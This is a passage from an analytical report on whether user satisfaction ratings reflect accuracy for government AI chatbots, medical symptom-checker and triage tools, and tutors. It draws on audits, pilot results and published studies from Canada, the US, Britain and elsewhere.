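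That is true of the exact number, but an estimate would be enough. If experts marked 400 randomly chosen conversations and found 90% of them correct, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. The agency already reviews more than 100,000 telephone calls a year, so 400 chatbot transcripts would be a small addition.

The figures the Canada Revenue Agency has published since then measure how much people use the chatbot. Its *Canadians experience improved service delivery and responsiveness from the CRA* (2026) reports that the chatbot held over 445,000 sessions between 23 February and 30 April 2026, "allowing users to find their own answers" to more than 657,000 questions. The agency gave neither an accuracy rate nor a satisfaction score with these counts. If the chatbot was 90% accurate, as in testing, about 66,000 of the answers were wrong. The briefing notes also say that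 chatbot sessions "eliminate phone calls that might have otherwise occurred". IRS officials had made a similar claim about their own chatbots without evidence.

The Canada Revenue Agency gives the public mixed messages about how far to trust its chatbot. In its update for the 2026 tax season, it promoted its online services, including the chatbot, as a way to "find reliable answers in minutes". But *CRA's online chat services* warns that the chatbot's information "may not be fully accurate" and tells users to consult human professionals or other online sources before making decisions. The warning is honest, but it leaves users to check answers they went to the chatbot for because they didn't know them.

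One outside test of the new chatbot gave a better result than Charlie's. An automated news summary, *Can you trust the CRA's AI-powered chatbot?*, describes nine conversations in which a tax expert, Joseph Devaney, found one plainly wrong response. The chatbot also struggled with vague prompts, such as one about reporting rules for bare trusts, in which the trustee only holds property for someone else. These results are consistent with a tool that is right most of the time, but nine conversations are too few to confirm the 90% figure.

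The Canadian government has been more open about another chatbot, AI Answers, which covers several departments, including the revenue agency. The Government of Canada (2025) published accuracy rates of 94%, 95% and 96.7% for three successive trials. Users asked 7,851 questions in total, and experts evaluated 30% of them. Like the 92% for telephone calls, these are the government's own marks, and an outside auditor might choose harder questions or mark more strictly. Still, they show that an agency can report a chatbot's accuracy while people are using it.

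### The IRS chatbot for people who owe tax

In the United States, TIGTA tested the automated chatbot of the IRS collection service, which deals mainly with people who owe tax or have not filed a return. Users click through a menu or type words into a search box, and the chatbot, which does not use generative AI, returns answers that staff have written in advance.

In March 2025 the auditors followed 206 paths through the menus, from the opening prompt to the closing survey. They judged that 29 responses (14%) needed improvement. Some sent taxpayers to a broken link, and one offered a form to download without instructions for completing it. The auditors also typed 53 keywords into the search box. For 44 of them (83%), the chatbot either didn't recognise the keyword or gave an insufficient response. When they typed "Debit Card", it repeated its opening menu. For some terms it displayed computer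 code. The Spanish version had no search box.

The chatbot therefore worked fairly well when people chose from its options and badly when they used their own words. An audit that only followed the menus would have missed the larger problem. However, the percentages do not show how often taxpayers ran into these failures, because TIGTA counted rare and common keywords equally.

Users can recognize most of these failures at once, unlike the wrong answers on the Canadian telephone lines. Someone who types "Debit Card" gets the opening menu again, and someone who types another term gets computer code. User ratings are good at finding this sort of fault, and the IRS did ask for them. When a session ended without a transfer to an employee, a two-question survey asked whether the information had been helpful. The chatbot then thanked users and told them, "We are collecting the information to help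 improve our service." When TIGTA asked to see the results, IRS officials said that they neither collected nor reviewed them.

Section 280 of OMB's Circular A-11 requires agencies to survey the users of designated services, make sure that they receive the feedback, and act on it. The IRS's collection chatbot and its live chat with employees are both designated services, and TIGTA concluded that the IRS was not complying for either. The IRS had not offered a survey after live chats since September 2022, and in December 2025 it still had not submitted a replacement to OMB for approval.

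The IRS also knew little about how well its live chats were going. TIGTA classed 54% of the chats recorded in 2023 and 2024 as unresolved, including those where the person left before an employee joined. It warned that the figure was imprecise because employees had sometimes entered several closing codes for one chat, or none. The IRS could not find out why chats went unresolved because employees had nowhere to record the reason. It made live chat permanent in June 2025 without assessing whether it worked.

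The Canadian agency had a satisfaction score that covered few callers and an accuracy score that missed many incomplete answers. But the IRS had neither score for its collection chatbot, so the auditors had no favourable figure to contradict.

The IRS agreed with all nine of TIGTA's recommendations. It said it had fixed the broken links and the insufficient keyword responses, and had asked its supplier to add a Spanish search box and a space for written comments in the survey.

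### New York City's MyCity chatbot

Journalists ran the best-known test of a government chatbot. New York City launched the MyCity chatbot, which used Microsoft's AI services, in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. In March 2024 The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, reported that the chatbot was telling people they could do things that were illegal. It said landlords did not have to accept tenants who pay with housing vouchers, although the city bans discrimination by source of income in nearly all cases. It told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips. It also said shops could refuse cash, which city law had forbidden since 2020.

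Journalists look for failures, so their tests cannot show how often the chatbot was wrong, and a system from 2023 is a poor guide to what current models can do. The mistakes they found all overstated what the law allows landlords or employers to do. Business owners have little reason to click thumbs down when they are told they can do what they hoped to do.

Eric Adams, then the mayor, admitted that some answers were wrong but kept the chatbot online as a pilot, with a warning not to treat its responses as legal advice. The chatbot stayed online for the rest of his term. In January 2026 his successor, Zohran Mamdani, who was looking for city budget savings, called the chatbot unusable and said he would shut it down.

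## Where governments measured both ratings and accuracy, did the two move together?

Britain and Canada have each published user ratings and accuracy figures from several rounds of testing a government chatbot. Accuracy rose in both countries, but satisfaction with Britain's GOV.UK Chat stayed flat and positive feedback on Canada's AI Answers fell. These figures do not prove that users are indifferent to accuracy, because the users, questions and chatbots changed between rounds and one of the British surveys was tiny.

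### Flat satisfaction with GOV.UK Chat

In late 2023 the team behind GOV.UK Chat invited 1,000 people to try a prototype. Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that most of those who answered a survey liked it. Experts who checked a sample of the answers found that overall they fell short of the accuracy required for GOV.UK, and that a few presented false information as fact. Two pilots followed, a much larger one on the web in 2024 and a smaller one in the GOV.UK phone app in 2025.

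| | First trial, 2023 | App pilot, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People given access | 1,000 | 641 |
| Survey responses | 157 | 45 |
| Found it useful | Nearly 70% | 73% |
| Satisfied | Just under 65% | 64% |
| Answers accurate | 76% or 80% | 90% |
| Language model | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 |

The Government Digital Service gives 76% as its "earliest benchmark" for accuracy, while a minister, Vallance (2024), put the accuracy of the first trial's answers at 80% in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament. Accuracy therefore rose by either 14 or 10 percentage points, depending on which starting figure is used.

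Only accuracy clearly improved, although the trade publication Government Transformation headlined its article *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots*. The Government Digital Service doesn't state that the 73% and 64% come from the 45 responses, but it lists no other survey for the app pilot, and 33 and 29 people out of 45 round to those percentages.

With 45 responses, the 64% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 50% to 78%. The margin for the first survey is about 7.5 points. Together, the two surveys are compatible with anything from a fall in satisfaction of about 16 points to a rise of 15, so satisfaction could have risen as much as accuracy did without the surveys detecting it. If the second survey had been as large as the first, it would have had about an 80% chance of detecting a 14-point rise.

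These margins account only for random sampling error. The 45 respondents were 7% of the people with access to the app pilot and may not have been typical of that group. The team also analysed 576 surveys from the web pilot, which would have given a margin of about four points, but its March 2026 results don't include a satisfaction rate from those surveys.

Users' expectations may also have risen between the surveys. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (Government Digital Service, 2026) cites figures from Ofcom, the communications regulator, that 54% of adults said they used AI tools, up from 31% a year earlier. People who use a good commercial assistant every day are probably harder to impress than people who had barely seen a chatbot in 2023, so a better chatbot could get the same ratings.

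The Government Digital Service also found that some of the first users dismissed the risk of errors in the chatbot's answers because they trusted GOV.UK. If people already assume that the answers are right, making more of them right will not raise satisfaction much.

### What the accuracy score counts

The team judges GOV.UK Chat on six criteria, which Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) sets out:

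- **Groundedness:** the answer keeps to the GOV.UK pages that the system retrieved.
- **Relevance and answer rate:** the chatbot addresses the question and correctly handles questions outside its scope.
- **Factual accuracy:** GOV.UK pages support every fact in the answer.
- **Factual completeness:** the answer includes all the necessary details.
- **Reliability:** the chatbot performs consistently.
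- **Reputational safety:** the chatbot avoids inappropriate or inaccurate content.

Much of the checking is automated. A language model marks the chatbot's answers against the team's ideal answers to sets of user questions. The chatbot's official transparency record, Government Digital Service's *DSIT*, lists factual precision and factual recall among its measures. On the usual definitions, precision is the share of the answer's statements that are correct, and recall is the share of the ideal answer's facts that the chatbot included. If the ideal answer about a benefit contains four facts and the chatbot gives three of them and nothing else, its precision is 100% and its recall is 75%.

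Content designers and subject experts, some from other departments, also read and score real conversations. Automated monitoring of the live service flags possible problems for people to review. The team has not explained how it combines the automated and human scores into the 90% figure, and its test sets are not public, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation.

Another minister, Lloyd (2026), told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government assesses the chatbot through "structured user testing and independent evaluation". The AI Security Institute, a separate government body, tested the chatbot's safety, but the published descriptions of the accuracy marking mention only the team itself and other parts of government.

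One explanation for the flat satisfaction is the strict pass mark, which fails partly correct answers. Some of the rise from 76% to 90% may therefore have come from adding details that users would not have known were missing. A claimant who is told three of the four conditions for a benefit may be just as pleased as one who is told all four.

The accuracy score also appears to leave out questions the chatbot doesn't answer. By March 2026 it answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If 90% of those answers were accurate, about 79 of every 100 such questions got an accurate answer, nine got a flawed one and 12 got none. People who got no answer have good reason to be dissatisfied, as do those who wanted an adviser with access to their personal records, which the chatbot cannot offer, but neither problem would lower its accuracy score.

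### The speed test

Users also care how long they wait. The Government Digital Service asked 144 people for feedback on answers at four simulated speeds and in three response modes. Satisfaction rose when answers came faster, though the service has not published the size of the effect. Because the speeds were simulated, the faster answers were presumably no more accurate, which suggests that satisfaction can rise without a gain in accuracy.

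Speed could also have hidden an effect of accuracy on satisfaction, because the more powerful models were slower. If users liked the better answers but disliked the longer waits, the two effects could have cancelled out and left satisfaction flat. Checking this would require response times for the 2023 prototype, but the published results give only the later average.

Streaming can make the chatbot feel faster by displaying the start of an answer while the model is still writing the rest. Users liked it in tests. However, a second language model currently checks each finished answer before the user sees it, and with streaming people could read part of an answer before that check. The team is considering streaming but would first have to redesign some of its safeguards.

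### GOV.UK Chat since its launch

The chatbot became available in the app without publicity on 26 March 2026 and officially launched on 14 May. By then, more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions. The Government Digital Service reported "the same level of performance" as in the pilot but gave no new figure for accuracy or satisfaction. The early users were also a small, self-selected group. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the app had 563,000 registered users that month and that they had to opt in to the chatbot. In August, *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (Government Digital Service, 2026) still described the chatbot as experimental.

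The consumer organisation Which? tried the live chatbot on a few of its readers' tax questions. The chatbot correctly explained the £1,000 tax-free allowance for rental income and the deadline for new landlords to register. But it did not mention that landlords must choose between the allowance and deducting their actual expenses, or that mortgage interest is not a simple deductible expense. It repeatedly refused to answer a question about how to reduce inheritance tax, even after the writer rephrased it.

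These two responses could easily have opposite effects on ratings and accuracy. A landlord would probably like the first, since he cannot see what is missing, while an expert might fail it as incomplete. The person asking about inheritance tax would be annoyed by the refusal, but it contains no facts for an expert to mark wrong. Users who want to complain also have to find the feedback form in a three-dot menu, so the live service may collect few ratings of either kind.

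### Canada's AI Answers

AI Answers is a chatbot for the Canadian government's main website, separate from the tax agency's chatbot. It answers in up to four sentences, usually with one link. Canadian Digital Service's *AI Answers* (2025) reported that 88% of feedback in the first trial was positive. Experts who checked answers to 800 questions found 95% accuracy in English and 94% in French. The Canada.ca Experience Office, the team that runs the chatbot, later added results from two more trials.

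| | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | June–July 2025 | October–November 2025 | December 2025–January 2026 |
| Questions asked | 1,763 | 2,866 | 3,222 |
| Web pages inviting users | 2 | 12 | 112 |
| Answers accurate | 94% | 95% | 96.7% |
| Answers fully correct and useful | 66% | 80.5% | No figure given |
| Positive feedback | 88% | 77% | 65% |

The office wrote that positive feedback "held at 65%" in the third trial, although it had fallen 12 points since the second trial and 23 since the first. The programme for a conference session on the chatbot, FWD50's *Build experts into AI. Don't bolt audits on* (2026), gives an average of 76% positive feedback across four trials, which does not show this fall.

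The fall most likely happened because the trials reached different people with different questions. In the first trial, the invitation appeared on the page where people sign in to government accounts. For the third, departments put banners on pages about subjects such as unemployment insurance, public service pensions and Indian status (the legal status of some Indigenous people). Someone who has just lost their job and asks whether they qualify for support has a harder question, and more to lose, than someone who can't find the sign-in button. In the second trial, 12% of questions were about the chatbot itself, and the team gave it a page from which to answer them only after the trial.

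Comparing ratings and accuracy on the same topic across trials would largely solve this problem. Immigration would be a good choice, since it was the largest topic in both of the first two trials, but the office has published no such breakdown. It also has not published the number of people who left feedback, so outsiders cannot calculate a margin of error for the ratings.

Even the rise in accuracy is uncertain. According to the office's later account, experts checked 13% of questions in the first trial, or about 230, which contradicts the earlier figure of 800. The smaller number fits better with the office's statement that experts evaluated 30% of questions over the three trials, because with 800 the share would be nearly 38%. The rise from 94% to 96.7% is larger than chance would normally produce if the experts checked a random 800 questions, but chance could explain it if they checked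 only 230. The marking also changed, as AI marked 174 of the 1,155 answers in the third trial's sample.

The stricter measure gives clearer evidence of improvement. The share of answers that were fully correct and useful, which the office calls "golden", rose from 66% to 80.5% between the first two trials. That rise is too large to be explained by chance, even with the smaller sample. Positive feedback fell by 11 points over the same period. This is the clearest divergence between ratings and accuracy in either programme, although the change of users could still explain it.

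It would be a mistake to rank AI Answers, at 96.7%, above GOV.UK Chat, at 90%. In the first Canadian trial, 28% of answers counted as accurate without being fully correct and useful, and the British assessors might have failed many of those. The Canada School of Public Service's *The AI Answers Solution, by Employment and Social Development Canada* (2026) reports that ChatGPT scored 56% on a standard set of questions about Canadian government services. That score should also be treated with caution, because the presenters specified neither the version of ChatGPT nor the pass mark.

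In both countries, the chatbots' users were less positive than the experts, perhaps because of delays, refusals and links to general pages. The reverse was true of Canada's tax telephone lines, where callers were far more positive than the auditors. A high or low satisfaction score is therefore weak evidence of whether a chatbot's answers are right.

### Ratings and audits of the same answers

The first Canadian trial had high figures for both measures, with 88% positive feedback and 94% accuracy, but these figures do not show that the answers users liked were also the ones experts found correct. The wrong answers could all be among those users disliked, or all among those they liked.

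The third trial's figures allow a firmer conclusion, that most negative ratings were about something other than an outright error. At its rates, users would dislike 350 of every 1,000 answers, but only 33 would be wrong. Even if users disliked all 33, experts would have judged the other 317 disliked answers, or 91%, accurate. This assumes that the answers people rated were as accurate as the ones experts sampled. If people mostly left ratings when the chatbot got something wrong, the share of disliked answers that were accurate would be smaller.

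Neither programme has published ratings matched to audited answers, though both seem to have much of the data needed to do so. In its web pilot, the Government Digital Service reviewed the 2,135 questions asked by the 576 people whose surveys it analysed, so it could evidently link a person's survey to their conversation. But people asked nearly four questions each on average, and an overall satisfaction rating cannot show which answer disappointed them.

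AI Answers is better placed to compare ratings with accuracy, because it collects feedback on single answers. According to an early description of its code, *React app for learning and ux research for gen AI applications*, the chatbot's database stores experts' scores and users' feedback, and links the feedback to a conversation by an ID number. Canada.ca's *Iterative design for AI help applications*, a guide for Canadian government teams, recommends asking users "How was this answer?" and letting dissatisfied users choose a reason, such as "incomplete" or "incorrect". Its measures of success are how many users report that the chatbot solved their problem and how accurate the answers are rated, but it doesn't recommend comparing the two for each answer.

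Comparing only the answers that happened to be both rated and audited would probably not show whether users notice mistakes. Experts in the second Canadian trial checked 994 answers and found about 50 wrong. If users had rated one answer in ten, only about five of those wrong answers would have a rating. The experts would need to deliberately choose rated answers to check, including many that users liked.

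## Can patients tell safe triage advice from unsafe advice?

Medical researchers have had lay people and experts judge the same answers, which the British and Canadian chatbot teams have not done. The lay people rated accurate answers a little higher than inaccurate ones, but they approved of both so often that few of the errors would have shown up in their ratings. Studies of triage tools in use seldom compare each patient's rating with whether the advice was safe, and they usually collect the ratings before anyone can know how the patient fared.

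### Doctors and lay people on the same answers

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test. The study used 150 questions that members of the public had posted on HealthTap, a website where registered doctors reply. One parent, for example, asked when to worry about a three-month-old's cough. GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, wrote an answer to each question. Four practising physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing yes, maybe or no. Based on their judgments, 56% of the answers had high accuracy and 44% had low accuracy.

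The researchers chose 30 high-accuracy AI answers, 30 low-accuracy AI answers and 30 answers by doctors, and ran three experiments with about 100 online participants in each. Every participant read ten questions with one answer each. In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% to 53% of the time, no better than chance, and were about as confident when wrong as when right.

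In the second experiment, participants imagined they were the patient and rated answers without knowing who had written them. The first row of the table shows the share of participants who called an answer valid, and the other rows show average scores on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Doctors' answers | AI answers, high accuracy | AI answers, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
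| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfying | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Easy to understand | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

In the 2025 NEJM AI study *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, people rated inaccurate AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers and were about as willing to follow them.

Comparing AI with doctors is a poor test of whether people can spot a bad answer, because the doctors' answers were forum posts, some hasty and misspelt, and participants found them harder to understand. Comparing the accurate AI answers with the inaccurate ones is fairer, because the same model wrote both.

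The accurate AI answers received slightly better ratings than the inaccurate ones on every measure. For validity, trust and satisfaction, however, Shekar and colleagues reported significant differences only between the accurate AI answers and the doctors' answers, so chance may explain the gap between the accurate and inaccurate AI answers.

Even if the gap is real, the link between users' judgments and the accuracy of individual answers is too weak to be of much use to a health service. Suppose that a chatbot gives 100 answers, 56 accurate and 44 inaccurate, and that users call them valid at the rates in the table. They would reject about nine answers, six of them inaccurate, so a rejection is a reasonable hint that an answer is wrong. But of the 91 answers they accepted, 38 would be inaccurate. That is 42%, hardly better than the 44% among all the answers, so the service would learn almost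 nothing from users' approval.

One of the questions shows why errors are hard to spot. Someone asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. GPT-3 said the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. A reader who doesn't know the cause cannot tell that GPT-3's answer is worse, and its cautious wording may even make it sound more responsible.

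### What counted as an inaccurate answer

The low-accuracy group included a wide range of answers. The researchers gave each physician's verdict three points for yes, two for maybe and one for no, and classed an answer as low-accuracy if it scored nine or fewer out of 12. One yes and three maybes add up to nine, so an answer could be in this group even if no physician had rejected it. People who said they would follow low-accuracy advice were therefore not necessarily willing to do something dangerous.

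The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. Three of the four later marked the doctors' answers too, again knowing the source, and gave the AI's answers significantly lower marks for accuracy, strength and completeness. Six other physicians marked both sets without knowing the source and found no significant difference. Some of this contrast may reflect differences between the two groups of physicians, but the original group probably marked some answers down because an AI had written them. If so, some of the answers that lay people were judged wrong to trust may have been acceptable, and lay people may be better judges than the study suggests.

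The third experiment provides a little more evidence that patients can tell the difference. The researchers told participants at random that the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. The "doctor" label raised trust in the accurate AI answers but made no significant difference to trust in the inaccurate ones. If people had gone by the label alone, the label should have raised trust in both.

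GPT-3 is a very old model, and current ones make far fewer mistakes of this kind. People will therefore see fewer bad answers, but nothing in the study suggests that the remaining ones would be easier to spot. A more serious limitation is that the participants were not ill. Most were between 18 and 49, and they were judging advice about someone else's body. Real patients know their own symptoms and history, which might help them notice when an answer doesn't fit. But they may also be frightened and keen to hear that nothing is wrong.

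### Emergency patients who never saw the advice

*Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker* (Fraser, 2022) reports an older study with real patients, which at first seems to show satisfied users receiving unsafe advice. In 2019, 40 people waiting in a Rhode Island emergency department entered their symptoms into Ada, a widely used symptom checker. On average, 84.6% of them agreed with each of seven favourable statements about how easy and quick it was to use. Three emergency physicians reviewed Ada's advice in the 37 cases with usable data. At least two of the three considered it unsafe in five cases, or 14%.

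The patients never saw Ada's advice, because the study version emailed its results to the researchers. The patients were rating a questionnaire, and they could be right that it was easy to fill in. These figures therefore don't show that patients mistook unsafe advice for safe advice.

Other answers in the same survey were much less favourable.

| What the survey asked | Favourable answers |
|---|---|
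| Would it be easy to learn to use? | 93% |
| Would you recommend it to a friend in need of similar help? | 70% |
| Were you satisfied with it? | 33% |
| Was it enjoyable? | 23% |

So a satisfaction score, as public bodies normally use the term, would have been 33%. Fraser suggests that it would have been higher if the patients had received their results, and one patient complained of having "wanted the diagnosis". Many were also in pain. Either a company advertising the system or a critic of it could therefore have cited the same 40 people, surveyed on the same day, by choosing which question to quote.

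The 14% is also uncertain, because with only 37 cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 29%. Only two cases were rated unsafe by all three physicians. In some others, Ada's main recommendation was not urgent enough, but its list of possible conditions included one with more urgent advice. Counting the most urgent advice anywhere in the report would cut the unsafe share from 14% to 5%. None of the five patients given unsafe advice came to harm in the emergency department, but nobody tracked what happened to them after they left.

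### When users say that a tool helped

Surveys by the makers of triage tools tend to be larger and more flattering. In *A multinational survey of patient utilization*, Gellert, Orzechowski and colleagues (2023) surveyed 2,113 users of Symptomate, an online symptom checker, in early 2021. About 80% said they were likely to use it again, which the researchers took as a sign of high satisfaction. Only about 1% of users responded to the survey. Eight of the nine researchers worked for Infermedica, which makes Symptomate, and the ninth advised the company.

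The researchers asked people what they intended to do, but didn't check what they then did or whether the advice was safe. Of the users whom Symptomate had advised to go to an emergency department, only 12% said they would go, while 24%, or roughly 170 people, planned to stay at home. If the advice was right, many of them were taking a serious risk. But Symptomate gave this advice to a third of all respondents, so it may have been sending people to hospital without good reason. The 80% figure is compatible with either possibility.

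In the same survey, 70% of those told to look after themselves at home said they would, which may mean that people follow reassuring advice more readily. Perhaps many had wanted to stay at home anyway. A Dutch survey, discussed below, found no such pattern, so the pattern may be specific to Symptomate's users or to its tendency to recommend emergency care.

None of these surveys had a control group, so they can't show whether a tool made people more satisfied. Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial in Berlin, reported in *Impact of a Symptom Checker App on Patient-Physician Interaction* (2025). They recruited 442 walk-in patients with less urgent problems at two emergency departments and an emergency practice. Half used Ada before seeing a doctor, and half had the usual care.

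Afterwards, patients rated their interaction with the doctor on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 78.5 among those who had used Ada and 80.8 among those who had not. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the result makes it very unlikely that using Ada produced a gain of five points, the smallest gain the researchers had decided would matter. Satisfaction with care was the same in both groups.

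Yet 40% of the people who had used Ada said it had helped their interaction with the doctor, and 2% said it had harmed it. These people may have noticed a benefit that the satisfaction scale didn't measure. It is at least as likely that they rated the app generously because it had kept them occupied while they waited. Either way, a service that surveyed only its users would have reported that Ada helped twenty times as many people as it harmed, and would have missed that users and non-users were equally satisfied.

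Everyone in the trial had already decided to seek care, so it could not test whether Ada's advice would have kept the right people at home. Another limitation is that two in five doctors did not look at Ada's report, although satisfaction was no higher among patients whose doctors did.

### Tools with both ratings and a safety check

Few studies of triage tools in everyday use have measured both patients' views and safety. The fullest is *Self-triage for acute primary care via a smartphone application* (Verzantvoort, Teunis and colleagues, 2018), which studied a Dutch app called "Should I see a doctor?". The app asks about symptoms and advises people to contact a doctor, look after themselves or wait and see. A survey popped up straight after use, and 4,456 people with a current medical problem answered it. Nurses telephoned some of them within 24 hours for an ordinary triage call, which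 gave 126 cases in which a nurse and the app had assessed the same complaint.

According to the study's summary, 89% of users were "neutral" to "very satisfied". A third of all users chose "neutral", so 56% were satisfied in the usual sense.

The nurses agreed with the app in 81% of cases. In 11% (14 of 126 people), the app had advised against calling a doctor when the nurse thought the person should call. That figure understates the risk to people who were told not to call, because the app gave only 43 people that advice and the nurses disagreed with it for one in three of them. None of the 14 had life-threatening symptoms. Some may have got worse between using the app and speaking to the nurse, so the app's advice to them could have been right when it was given.

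Satisfaction depended heavily on whether users found the app clear, but not on whether it told them to stay at home or call a doctor. This is evidence against the suspicion that patients rate a tool highly just because it gives them good news. But satisfied users were more likely to say they would follow the advice, so a clear and pleasant app may lead people to follow its bad advice as readily as its good advice.

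During the calls, 19 people said they were dissatisfied and gave 21 reasons. Only one reason was that the clinic had given different advice, although the nurses had disagreed with the app about 24 people. Two people complained that the app was too quick to send them to a doctor. Most complaints were that users could not enter all their symptoms or tell the whole story.

Those complaints may be more useful for safety than the satisfaction score. The researchers knew which medical complaint the patient had chosen in the app for ten of the 14 under-triaged cases, and in six of those ten the nurse had used a different one. For instance, one person had entered a cough, but the nurse handled the case as a sick child. Patients who say that the app didn't let them explain their problem may have identified why its advice was wrong, even though they can't tell whether it was. Verzantvoort and colleagues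 did not report whether the 14 under-triaged people were less satisfied than the rest, which would answer the question directly.

A more recent study in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), *Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence vs General Practitioners Decision-Making in Same-Day Appointments Triage*, looked at 649 patients who asked for a same-day appointment in the first half of 2024. An AI tool called Visiba Triage assigned each request one of eight urgency levels and agreed with the general practitioner (GP) in 84% of cases. When it erred, it was usually too cautious. GPs did not class any case as an emergency if the tool had called it non-urgent.

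Patients aged 60 or over were much less satisfied than younger ones, with about a quarter of the odds of giving a higher rating. If the tool was just as accurate for them, their ratings probably reflect the difficulty of using it. If it was less accurate, the low ratings pointed to a safety problem. Distinguishing the two requires accuracy figures for each age group, which are rare. Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, found no study that had compared accuracy between age groups, or between any other social groups.

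Their review also shows how little is known about safety in general. They found four eligible studies of real patients in primary care published since 2015, including the Dutch one. Under-triage ranged from 2% to 17%. None of the studies assessed adverse events or followed patients over time. All four tools followed fixed rules, so this evidence doesn't cover generative systems such as ChatGPT Health, which researchers tested in 2026.

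*Triage Accuracy and the Safety of User-Initiated Symptom Assessment* (Liu, Kaila and Koskela, 2024) compared Omaolo, Finland's national symptom checker, with nurses who saw the same 877 patients. Omaolo gave less urgent advice than the nurse in 151 cases (17%). In 130 of these, the advice was only one level less urgent, such as seeing a doctor within three days instead of one. The researchers counted those cases as safe, which put the share of safe assessments at 97.6%. A panel reviewed the other 21 cases and found no sign that anyone's safety had suffered, but five of its nine members worked on developing the tool. The study didn't collect patients' ratings.

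Health services are expanding these tools on weaker evidence than this. In July 2026 the NHS announced that it would speed up the introduction of an AI triage tool in its app, after a trial at a GP practice in Sussex. According to NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*, the trial cut the number of people queuing on the phone by 29% "while maintaining patient satisfaction levels". HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (2026) reports that the tool will go to more than 200,000 patients in London over the following year. All users of the app will get it by April 2028.

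Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* notes that the NHS has not published further details of the trial, including how many patients used the tool. A shorter telephone queue is a benefit for a practice with 23,000 patients. But satisfaction would probably stay steady whether the tool gave safe advice or under-triaged a tenth of its users, if those users couldn't tell that their advice was unsafe.

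### Why wrong reassurance gets a good rating

At nine in the evening, a triage app might tell a man with stomach pain that he probably has indigestion and can stay at home. The app is quick and clear, and he is relieved, so he taps "satisfied" when a survey appears. At four in the morning the pain is much worse, and a surgeon later removes his appendix. His rating was honest, but he gave it seven hours before he had reason to doubt the advice, and it is still recorded as a success.

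Patients notice over-triage more easily than under-triage. A woman whom the app sends to hospital for indigestion may wait four hours to hear that she is fine, and she can then report that the trip was unnecessary. Feedback collected later would therefore contain more complaints about excessive caution than about false reassurance, even if both mistakes were equally common. A team that adjusted its tool to reduce complaints could make it less safe.

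Asking people again a week later would not help much, because most people who receive wrong reassurance come to no harm. They recover anyway, or they seek help when they get worse, as the Dutch app always advises them to do. Suppose 10,000 people use a tool that under-triages 11% of them, and 2% of those 1,100 people come to harm within the week. If all 22 changed their answer from satisfied to dissatisfied, the satisfaction score would fall by about 0.2 percentage points, which is too little for even a random survey of 2,000 users to detect. People in hospital are also among the least likely to fill in a survey, and the other 1,078, having recovered at home, would probably be even more pleased with the app than on the first evening.

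Medical records can reveal harm that ratings miss, because they don't depend on the patient knowing that the advice was wrong. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025) used them to study telephone triage in England, where staff work through questions with the help of software. It checked whether the patients in 98,946 calls went to an emergency department or were admitted to hospital in the next 24 hours. A hospital admission soon after advice to stay at home is a reason to examine the call, whatever the caller thought of it. The method misses patients who deteriorate after the first 24 hours, and an emergency department visit doesn't prove that the advice was unsafe, since some people go without needing to.

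## Do students who like an AI tutor learn more from it?

Students' ratings are a poor guide to how much a tutor has taught them. In one experiment, students found an AI tutor more engaging than their usual class and also learned more from it. But in another, students who had practised with an AI tutor did worse in an exam without realising it.

Teaching is easier to check than medical triage because a school can test students without the tutor to see what they have learned. Researchers can therefore compare three measures. A learning test measures what students can do on their own afterwards. An expert rubric, the usual way to audit a tutor's competence, is a list of criteria for marking the tutor's messages. A student rating records whether students liked the tutor or thought it helped.

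### Do the best-rated teachers teach the most?

Nearly all North American universities ask students to rate their teachers, and the ratings can affect a teacher's pay and promotion. The best evidence on whether the ratings reflect how much students learn comes from large courses divided into sections with different teachers. Suppose 20 teachers each teach one section of the same psychology course, with the same syllabus and final exam. If students learn more from the teachers they rate highly, the sections with higher average ratings should have higher average exam marks.

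In 1981 Peter Cohen combined 68 comparisons of this kind and found a correlation of 0.43, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Universities relied on that figure for decades. Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, argued that small studies had inflated Cohen's figure. A study of five sections needs a correlation of about 0.88 to reach statistical significance, while a study of 100 sections needs only 0.2. If journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will tend to report very high correlations.

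Small studies also give erratic results. Two from 1953, each covering five sections of introductory psychology, gave correlations of 0.89 and −0.80. The largest study that Uttl and colleagues found, with 190 sections, gave 0.04.

Uttl and colleagues concluded from all the studies together that ratings and learning "are not related", which is slightly too strong. The plain average correlation across the studies is still positive, so the conclusion depends on how one corrects for problems such as small-study bias. When they corrected Cohen's data for that bias, a correlation of 0.27 remained. Even if that is the true figure, ratings would account for only about 7% of the variation in exam marks between sections. Students also mostly chose their own sections, so some of the correlation may come from able students choosing popular teachers.

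These studies compare one teacher with another, but a school choosing between two versions of an AI tutor needs to know whether students can tell which way of teaching works better for them.

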